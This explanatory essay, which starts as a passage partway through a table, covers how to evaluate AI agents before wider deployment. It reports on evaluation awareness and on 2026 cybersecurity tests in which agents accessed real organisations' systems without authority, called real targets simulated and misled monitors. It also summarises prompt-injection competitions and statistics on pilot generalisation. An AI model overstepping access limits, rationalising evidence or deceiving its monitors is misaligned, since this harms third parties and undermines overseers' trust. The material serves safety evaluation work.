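| A mathematics competition | 99.93% | 1.5% |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.08% |

The mathematics problems were as recognisable as the scheming tests, yet the model seldom mentioned grading while solving them. However, a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so the rarity of such mentions doesn't prove that it was unaware.

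Obvious tests and real use involve different tasks, so a difference in behaviour between them doesn't show that the model was responding to being tested. The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from experiments that alter this awareness and keep the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two such experiments. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed reasoning about being tested in a model's written thoughts, and this changed how often the model took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted the internal signals linked to test awareness. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model.

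*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who describe recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities that vary independently.

Awareness of being tested changes the behaviour of some models in some tests, and an evaluator can't assume that the change is always for the better. Test results make a system look safer than it is if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being observed, and more dangerous than it is if the model takes risks because it treats the situation as unreal. There is no standard correction for either error. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier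 model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Deployment simulation reduces this problem but may not remove it. The detection figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations that it had begun itself. Before a real release, the new model has to continue conversations begun by an older one, and it might notice the difference in style. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation noticeably affected whether other models judged it to be a test, and that rewriting up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would write that it was being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 2.2.

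### Why agents are harder to replay than chats

An agent's task is harder to replay than a chat, which requires little more than its text. The agent's next step depends on files, databases and outside services that have changed since the original task. Rebuilding all of them is often impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. A coding task may also involve hundreds of tool calls, and once the new model does something the old one didn't, the record no longer shows what would have happened next.

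Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by having another model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's agent Codex, chosen from those for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code. The simulating model could see the original record of the task, run commands on the code as it was at the time, look up how tools had responded in other tasks, and read from network services but not change anything on them.

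In a test of realism, a judging model was shown two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was produced without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it was produced with all of it, about the 50% expected from guessing.

This is impressive, but a simulation that looks real may still be wrong. Suppose a simulated tool reports that a file has 200 lines when the real file has 2,000. The judge could not detect the error, yet the agent might delete the file at one length and keep it at the other. The team also spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this judge while strengthening the judge itself, and a different judge might find flaws that this one missed.

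Rates of misbehaviour are a better check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had with the real ones. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but did not report how it later behaved. The method's forecasts have therefore been tested for chat, but for agents there are only promising early results.

For the refund agent, the retailer could restore its order database to the date of each past request and simulate only the payment service. The simulation should include the service's time-outs and error messages. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, and the double payments would not appear in a simulation where the service never fails.

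Long tasks are also hard to test, because a developer may have only days to test a model that will later work for weeks. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it began using its model Mythos Preview more widely as an agent within the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use.

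### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's study. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute called WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the final response in about 100,000 of them, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

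The estimates for recent models were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, the estimates are good enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but they are poor support for a claim that a rate is below a fixed limit. If an outsider measured 10 incidents per 100,000 responses, the true rate could plausibly be 3 or 30, and some errors were larger than that.

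For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they contain few situations where these kinds of misbehaviour could occur. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of agent tasks, which would let outsiders check developers' claims about agents as well as chatbots.

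### The testing incidents of summer 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, other organisations searched their own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, which made up three incidents. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. OpenAI reported the same kind of mistake in that partner's tests of OpenAI's models, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*.

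AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar problem in the UK institute's own work. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. It found no evidence of resulting harm, though in the most serious case that was only because a volunteer refused to accept malicious code.

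Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, and 10 in 122 is about 8%. The second figure is nearly 2,000 times the first, which is a sign that both depend mostly on the conditions of the tests. Neither estimates how often agents do such things in ordinary use, for several reasons:

- The testers had told the agents to break into something, which few customers do, and had removed safeguards that the released products have.
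- Some of the tasks had no solution that the agent could reach within the intended limits. Nobody knows how often ordinary users set such tasks.
- The 141,006 runs are those in which Anthropic believed at the time that a model could have reached the internet, whether or not they met the other conditions that led to the incidents.
- AISI's runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.
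- The mix of models matters. Nine of the 10 runs came from 43 with Claude Mythos 5, one came from 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none came from 44 with five other models.

Anthropic's count was also incomplete, as it later found a fourth incident among records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incidents as serious.

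The incidents prove that these models can act this way against real targets. Anthropic had seen no warning of anything so severe in its tests before release. The company says it had never set an exercise that had no permitted solution and also gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Making the old exercises more realistic would not have filled this gap in the test tasks.

### When an agent takes a real target for a simulated one

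In several of these runs, the models treated real systems as part of a test and behaved worse. In July, Anthropic attributed this mainly to the models' false but arguably reasonable belief that they were in a test, since the prompts had said there was no internet access. Discussions of evaluation awareness usually concern the opposite effect, where a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

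In a later, more critical assessment, Anthropic reran parts of the records with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but clearer signs that the targets were real made little difference to its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and that the company should not have inferred the model's beliefs from its writing. The model's written reasoning would also have misled some of Anthropic's automated monitors, which accepted that the targets were simulated.

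An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, which Anthropic at first took as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic also restarted this model from the same point many times, it stopped in only about one run in 20. The original run alone would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model's output had described the setting, or the people in it, as fake. Mythos 5's output had also described the real internet as fake, so a harmful action in a simulation can't be dismissed merely because the model labelled the setting that way. The percentages don't show how often these actions would occur in ordinary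 use, because the simulation used another model to try to provoke bad behaviour.

More realistic tests would help only if the models' behaviour depended on realism, and for one model it didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Anthropic reran this case with different pieces of added information:

| Information added to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 continued to engage with the real system |
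|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the target was a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct message prohibiting access | 0% |

This model's behaviour depended on permission. A test that only made the target look more real would not have shown this, nor would a test whose instructions always spelled out the limits. Evaluators can find out what an agent's restraint depends on by changing one condition at a time. The retailer could give its refund agent the same doubtful request with and without signs that the customer is real, and with and without a written rule against paying. If the agent refuses only when the rule is there, its good test results don't carry over to requests that no written rule covers.

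## Why a narrow pilot is weak support for a broad claim

A pilot avoids several problems of laboratory tests because its customers, orders and payments are real, but they come from one setting. Suppose the retailer ran its clean pilot of 2,000 refund requests in its online bookshop. It now wants to use the agent in all its shops, which also sell furniture and electronics and operate in several countries. The pilot's upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of serious errors applies to requests like those in the bookshop, handled under the same conditions.

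### How a narrow pilot hides failures

People who volunteer for a pilot tend to be curious about the product and comfortable with it. They phrase requests clearly, and when the agent misunderstands them, they correct it before it pays the wrong amount. A customer who is angry about a late parcel and writing in a second language may do neither.

Companies also tend to start where success is most likely, perhaps in a shop with tidy records and an enthusiastic manager. If the shop's database contains no duplicate orders, an agent that never checks for them makes no mistakes as a result. Staff may also make the pilot easier by handling unusual requests themselves, so the agent's record covers only routine ones.

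Tight permissions can hide poor judgement. An agent that can pay out at most $100 can't make a $5,000 mistake, so its record mainly shows that the limit works. Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. For example, an agent can leak customer records by email only if it can both read the records and send email. The number of possible pairs rises from three with three tools to 45 with ten.

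A two-week pilot has only about a 4% chance of including any particular day of the year, such as the busiest day of the sales. It may also be too short for the agent's memory to fill with outdated notes, or for staff to stop watching closely.

Fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that serves a few hundred customers and may be shut down next month, but much more once it handles 10,000 requests a day.

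Finally, the agent may have worked alone in the pilot. After a wider release, customers' own agents might ask for refunds, and the retailer's stock agent might change the records that the refund agent reads. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that one agent can pass on a result that is wrong but correctly formatted. The next agent may mask the error, pass it on or turn it into a different one.

In the formula Σ P(x) × F(x), P(x) is the share of each kind of demand and F(x) is the chance of failure on that kind. Routine tasks and a lack of attackers distort P(x), while tidy records and patient users lower F(x). More requests from the same bookshop would not correct either problem.

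### A clean record under human review

Suppose staff approve each payment before it goes out, and stop a share c of the wrong ones. If the agent's own error rate is p, the pilot measures p × (1 − c). Its bound of 0.15% applies to that product, so the bound on the agent's own error rate is

0.15% / (1 − c).

If staff stop 90% of wrong payments, p could be as high as 1.5%. Without the review, the agent could make up to 150 serious errors a day instead of 15.

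The clean record does support a claim about the agent and its reviewers together, as long as both keep working as they did in the pilot, but that is hard to arrange. If the pilot lasted two weeks, the reviewers saw about 140 requests a day. At 10,000 a day, the same staff would have about a seventieth of the time for each request. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest treating a human reviewer as another component with its own probability of failure, and that probability would also have to be measured.

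The retailer can learn more from the same pilot if it records every payment that staff stopped or corrected. If staff stopped 18 wrong payments in 2,000 requests, the agent made at least 18 errors and its own error rate is around 0.9%, even though no customer received the wrong amount.

Staff may also stop payments that were correct, so somebody has to check each stopped payment. To judge the monitor in a self-driving car, Salako and Muhammad use a rule fixed in advance for when an intervention is needed, and apply it independently of what the monitor decided. Refunds are easier to judge, because the order record usually shows whether the customer was owed the money.

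The retailer can also remove the review for part of the pilot. It could let a random tenth of payments under $20 go out without approval and examine them all afterwards. In a pilot of 2,000 requests, this would put at most $4,000 at risk.

### When the mix of tasks changes

An agent can become less reliable without any change to its software. Suppose it makes a serious error on 0.01% of routine requests and 1% of unusual ones. In the bookshop, 5% of requests are unusual, so the overall error rate is

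0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.06%.

Across all the shops, 30% are unusual, and the rate becomes

0.70 × 0.01% + 0.30 × 1% ≈ 0.31%.

| Share of unusual requests | Overall error rate | Errors a day at 10,000 requests | Chance that a pilot of 2,000 has no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 | 82% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 6 | 30% |
| 30% | 0.31% | 31 | 0.2% |

The same agent would therefore have a clean pilot nearly one time in three in the bookshop, but about one time in 500 with the mix of requests found across all the shops.

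In practice the retailer doesn't know the two error rates, but it can still work out how much a change of mix weakens its bound. Let P(x) be the share of requests of kind x in the pilot, and Q(x) their share in the new use. If the agent's chance of failure on each kind stays the same, then

Σ Q(x) × F(x) ≤ R × Σ P(x) × F(x),

where R is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x). Unusual requests go from 5% to 30%, so R is 6, and the bound rises from 0.15% to 0.9%. This is the worst case, in which the agent fails only on unusual requests. The pilot can't rule it out because it included only about 100 of them.

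Easy tasks can also hide differences between models. In the experiment on chemical hazard statements by Tunctürk and colleagues, none of the three models failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven substances with several statements, the weakest model failed in 43% of its calls and the best in none. A buyer who piloted the models only on substances with a single statement would have seen no difference in their failure rates.

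### Kinds of request that the pilot never included

If the pilot contained no requests of some kind, Q(x)/P(x) has a zero in its denominator and the inequality gives no limit. Suppose 2% of requests across all the shops are of a kind the bookshop never receives, such as refunds for furniture that arrived in several deliveries. The pilot's bound covers the other 98%. Without other evidence, the agent might fail on every request in the remaining 2%, so the bound on the overall rate is

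0.98 × 0.15% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%,

or about 215 errors a day.

The agent is unlikely to fail every time, and the retailer may have good reasons to expect better, but those reasons have to come from outside the pilot. Another million requests in the bookshop without a failure would bring the first term close to zero but would not change the 2%.

A small test of the missing kind helps far more. If the agent handles 60 furniture refunds without an error, the rule of three limits its error rate on them to about 5%. With at least 90% confidence, the overall error rate is then no higher than

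0.98 × 0.15% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.25%.

The retailer can estimate the missing share by sorting a random sample of past requests from all its shops. Even then, by the rule of three, a kind of request that never appears in a sample of 2,000 could make up as much as 0.15% of requests. Where the mix is uncertain, Tunctürk and colleagues use a range of shares instead of a single figure. When they let the share of simple pages vary from 5% to 35%, rather than fixing it at 20%, their range for the failure rate of the majority vote widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

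### Energy savings that shrank as a programme spread

Researchers in other fields have measured how well early trials predict later results. One of the largest studies concerns letters that the company Opower sent to US households. The letters compared each household's electricity use with that of neighbours in similar-sized homes and gave energy-saving tips. Electricity companies ran the scheme as randomised trials in which some households received no letters.

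Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analysed 111 of these trials, with 8.6 million households. The letters reduced electricity use by an average of 1.7% in the first ten trials, but only 1.26% in the next 101. A forecast based on the first ten would therefore have been too high, even though their samples were large (about 508,000 households in total) and the sites were spread across the country.

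Allcott also tried to predict the later results by adjusting for differences between the households, such as whether they had electric heating. The two methods he used overestimated the average saving by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. In a nationwide programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. One of the adjustments made the forecast less accurate than the simple average from the first ten sites. His predictions for individual sites also did not correlate with the actual results.

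The early sites were unusually favourable in ways that the household data didn't capture. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were keener to adopt the scheme, and their customers responded more to it. Many utilities began with the heaviest users of electricity, who had the most to save, and added others later. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited for early results, and tended to get smaller savings when they joined.

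In an even earlier study, about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb received a similar comparison on cards hung on their doors. The effects were three to six times as large as those in Opower's first ten trials.

This can happen even when sites are chosen honestly. Allcott notes that starting with the most responsive customers makes sense when a company has limited capacity or doesn't know how well a programme works. But it is a mistake to assume that later customers will respond the same way.

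In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation to clear a neck artery was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. Wennberg and colleagues later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

### A teaching programme with two managers

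The organisation that runs a programme can matter as much as its customers. Several trials in developing countries had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. Kenya's government planned to do this nationally. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the approach would work as well under government management.

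Researchers randomly divided 192 Kenyan state schools into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher, one got a teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, and one got a teacher through the government, on the same contract the charity offered. After 17 months, test scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in schools with no extra teacher, enough to move an average pupil past about 7% of the others. In the government's schools, the gain was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

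These figures are adjusted for how well the schools were doing beforehand. The government's schools started with somewhat higher scores, apparently by chance. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bold and colleagues give good reasons for adjusting, but the result is less clear-cut than 0.18 versus 0.02 suggests.

The two groups hired teachers with similar success and put them in the right classes about equally often. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. But the government's teachers waited longer for their pay, and their schools received fewer monitoring visits. The plan to hire 18,000 teachers nationally also led the teachers' union to demand permanent jobs for them. Bold and colleagues found signs that this made keeping the job depend less on performance, but only among the teachers the government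 managed.

The government hired its 18,000 teachers four months after the trial began and a year before the final tests. It also left out the features that produced the largest gains in the trial, so the evidence had little influence on the programme it was meant to inform.

### What these trials imply for agents

The firm that operates an agent is part of the system, much as the charity and the government were part of the teaching programme. One company may keep its refund policy up to date, answer the agent's questions quickly and investigate complaints, while another may install the same agent and do none of these things. A pilot at the first company is therefore weak evidence that the agent would be safe at the second.

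An agent's results may differ between sites, even though software is easier to reproduce exactly than a teaching post. Opower's letters were also nearly the same everywhere, but the savings ranged from 0.50% at one site to 2.63% at another. Allcott thinks the differences came mainly from the customers and local conditions.

Wide use can also provoke reactions that a pilot doesn't. In Kenya, the union reacted, and fraudsters would probably react to a refund agent.

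Other features don't carry over as well. Both studies measured an average benefit, while a safety claim usually concerns rare harm, and an agent can be very useful at a site without being safe there. The direction of the bias can also differ, because a company that chooses to pilot its agent in a difficult shop may find more errors there than elsewhere. A company can also replay a new shop's past requests to the agent before it deals with any of that shop's customers, which isn't possible with teachers.

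Opower's households received the letters unless they opted out, and only about 0.6% did so in the first year. Many agent pilots instead use volunteers, so the people as well as the site may be unusually favourable.

### What determined attackers add

Ordinary customers may send the refund agent difficult requests, but they don't keep changing a message until the agent pays them by mistake. Public competitions show what happens when people are that persistent. Participants compete for prize money by trying to make agents in simulated settings do something harmful.

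*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize fund. Its 464 participants could plant text in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. After a successful attack in these scenarios, a reviewer who read only the final message would have approved the work.

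The participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and about eight on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are averages over people with very different skills, and a few experts strongly influenced them. Successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. But many of the successes may be variations on a few ideas, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates.

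The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single planted message, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. They didn't test attackers who adapt over a longer exchange with the agent.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger competition. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and produced over 62,000 violations of the agents' rules. Attacks in the conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks planted in other material. A pilot in which the agent reads only messages from trusted users would miss the kind of attack that succeeded more often.

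That difference persists in newer models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from an automated attacker. In OpenAI's tests with planted instructions, attacks succeeded at an average rate of 3.77%. The two sets of attacks differ in more than how they reach the model, so the ratio of the two rates is only a rough guide.

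*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that none of 140 valid multi-step attacks worked on two models from 2026 that were operating a web browser. This is encouraging, but if each attack independently had a 0.5% chance of success, all 140 would still fail about half the time. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that had resisted 6,000 public attempts to trick it. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

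The choice of scenarios also has a large effect on how often attacks succeed. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested one small model, gpt-oss-20b, in 21 scenarios, with 50 attacks in each. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, including three where none succeeded. A company whose pilot resembled one of those three would have seen no successful attacks.

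Suppose again that one in 1,000 requests to the refund agent contains an attack. At 10,000 requests a day, that is ten attacks a day. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, one will get through about every 20 days, and if 8.5% succeed, almost one a day will. But fraudsters who find a wording that works will use it again, so a successful attack leads to more attacks. If a fraudster sends a message 500 times in a day and it works half the time, the retailer makes 250 wrong payments. Some types of attack in the 2026 competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models, so a fraudster could probably reuse one at other companies.

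The models and attacks in these studies keep changing. The organisers of the 2026 competition had planned to repeat it with new scenarios, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August. It also describes a new contest that targets agents in the form companies release, which would remove one difference between these competitions and real use.

### When a shared mechanism can extend a narrow result

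Defenders of narrow pilots accept that the bookshop's result doesn't cover every shop, but say that critics ask too much of it. They argue that if the retailer wants to use the agent only in the bookshop, a pilot there is better evidence than a varied trial in which the bookshop is a small part. They add that companies often rely on results from elsewhere. For example, companies don't test a calculator separately in each shop, because people understand why it works and know that the reason doesn't depend on the shop.

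A pilot's good result supports a claim about a new setting when somebody can say what produced the result and show that it will be present there. Suppose a retailer tests a refund agent in its bookshop and wants to use it in its furniture shop. The agent never paid the wrong person in the pilot because the payment software can send money only to the card used for the order. The same software will block that error in the furniture shop, whatever customers write. If the retailer is 95% sure that the control worked in the bookshop and 80% sure that it will work the same way elsewhere, it can be at least 75% sure of both.

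But the control explains only part of the clean record, because it doesn't stop the agent from paying the right customer too much. The record may show no overpayments because the agent reads orders well, because the bookshop's orders are simple, or because staff corrected the agent's mistakes. Only the first explanation gives much reason for confidence about furniture orders.

Even a well-understood mechanism may depend on local conditions. Opower had a plausible account of why its letters worked and detailed data on the households, but the resulting forecasts were too high. Allcott suggests that differences between hospitals matter more for surgery than for drugs, because the result of an operation depends on the hospital's staff and equipment. Similarly, local conditions matter more for an agent's judgement about an ambiguous complaint than for its payment limit.

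Failures in different models can also have the same cause. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the others too, and that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. A single successful attack in a narrow pilot may therefore support a broader conclusion than many failed attacks.

A retailer that expects an agent to work in other shops for the same reason it worked in the pilot can test that reason by making a prediction. If the retailer thinks the agent succeeds because it reads orders well, the agent should also succeed with complicated orders. The retailer should write down this prediction and then try the agent on complicated orders, preferably in a shop where the explanation is most likely to fail.

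### Choosing sites and cases that teach more

The energy trials show how much can be gained from adding sites. The results of the 111 trials had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, while the typical uncertainty within a single trial was 0.18. Real differences between sites therefore had a standard deviation of about

√(0.45² − 0.18²) ≈ 0.41.

If a researcher uses one randomly chosen site to estimate the average for all sites, the typical error is 0.45. Adding unlimited households at that site reduces the error only to 0.41. Spreading the original number of households across four randomly chosen sites reduces it to about 0.27.

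Choosing sites at random is the standard protection against favourable sites, but it is difficult. Allcott describes an evaluation of an American job-training programme whose organisers first hoped to choose sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed to take part. Random choice also works best with many sites, because four random shops may all be similar. Researchers running other large American experiments, on housing and health insurance, chose cities that differed in size and region.

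The retailer could do the same and choose shops that differ in the ways most likely to cause errors:

| Shop | How it differs from the bookshop | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | Several deliveries and payments for one order | Mistakes in working out what the customer is owed |
| A recently acquired business | Duplicate and incomplete records, and no engineers nearby | Reliance on tidy data and quick support |
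| A shop abroad | Another language, currency and consumer law | Wrong rules or amounts |
| Electronics | Expensive goods and frequent fraud | Weakness against manipulation |

It can then decide how many requests of each kind to test. Suppose that across all the shops, 68% of requests are routine, 30% are unusual in ways that the bookshop has seen, and 2% are of the kind it never receives. If a test of several kinds produces no errors, the 95% upper bound on the overall error rate is about

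3 × the largest value of (share in full use / number tested).

The pilot already included 1,900 routine requests and 100 unusual ones. If the retailer adds 740 unusual requests and 60 of the missing kind, all three values are close to 0.00036 or slightly below. If none of the 800 new requests leads to a serious error, the bound for all the shops is about 0.11%. Another 800 requests from the bookshop would have left the bound above 2%.

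The bound assumes that the new requests are a fair sample of their kinds and reasonably independent, so the retailer should draw them from several shops and many customers. It also does not cover attackers, so the retailer needs to test the system with staged attacks by people who have a real incentive to succeed.

The 800 requests are also more likely to reveal a problem. If the agent fails on 1% of unusual requests, the retailer can expect about seven errors among the 740 and would almost certainly see at least one. Another 800 bookshop requests would contain only about 40 unusual ones and would probably produce no errors.

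Someone outside the product team should choose the shops, and the retailer should note which ones refuse. If the shops with the worst records all refuse, the safety claim shouldn't cover shops like them until at least one has taken part.
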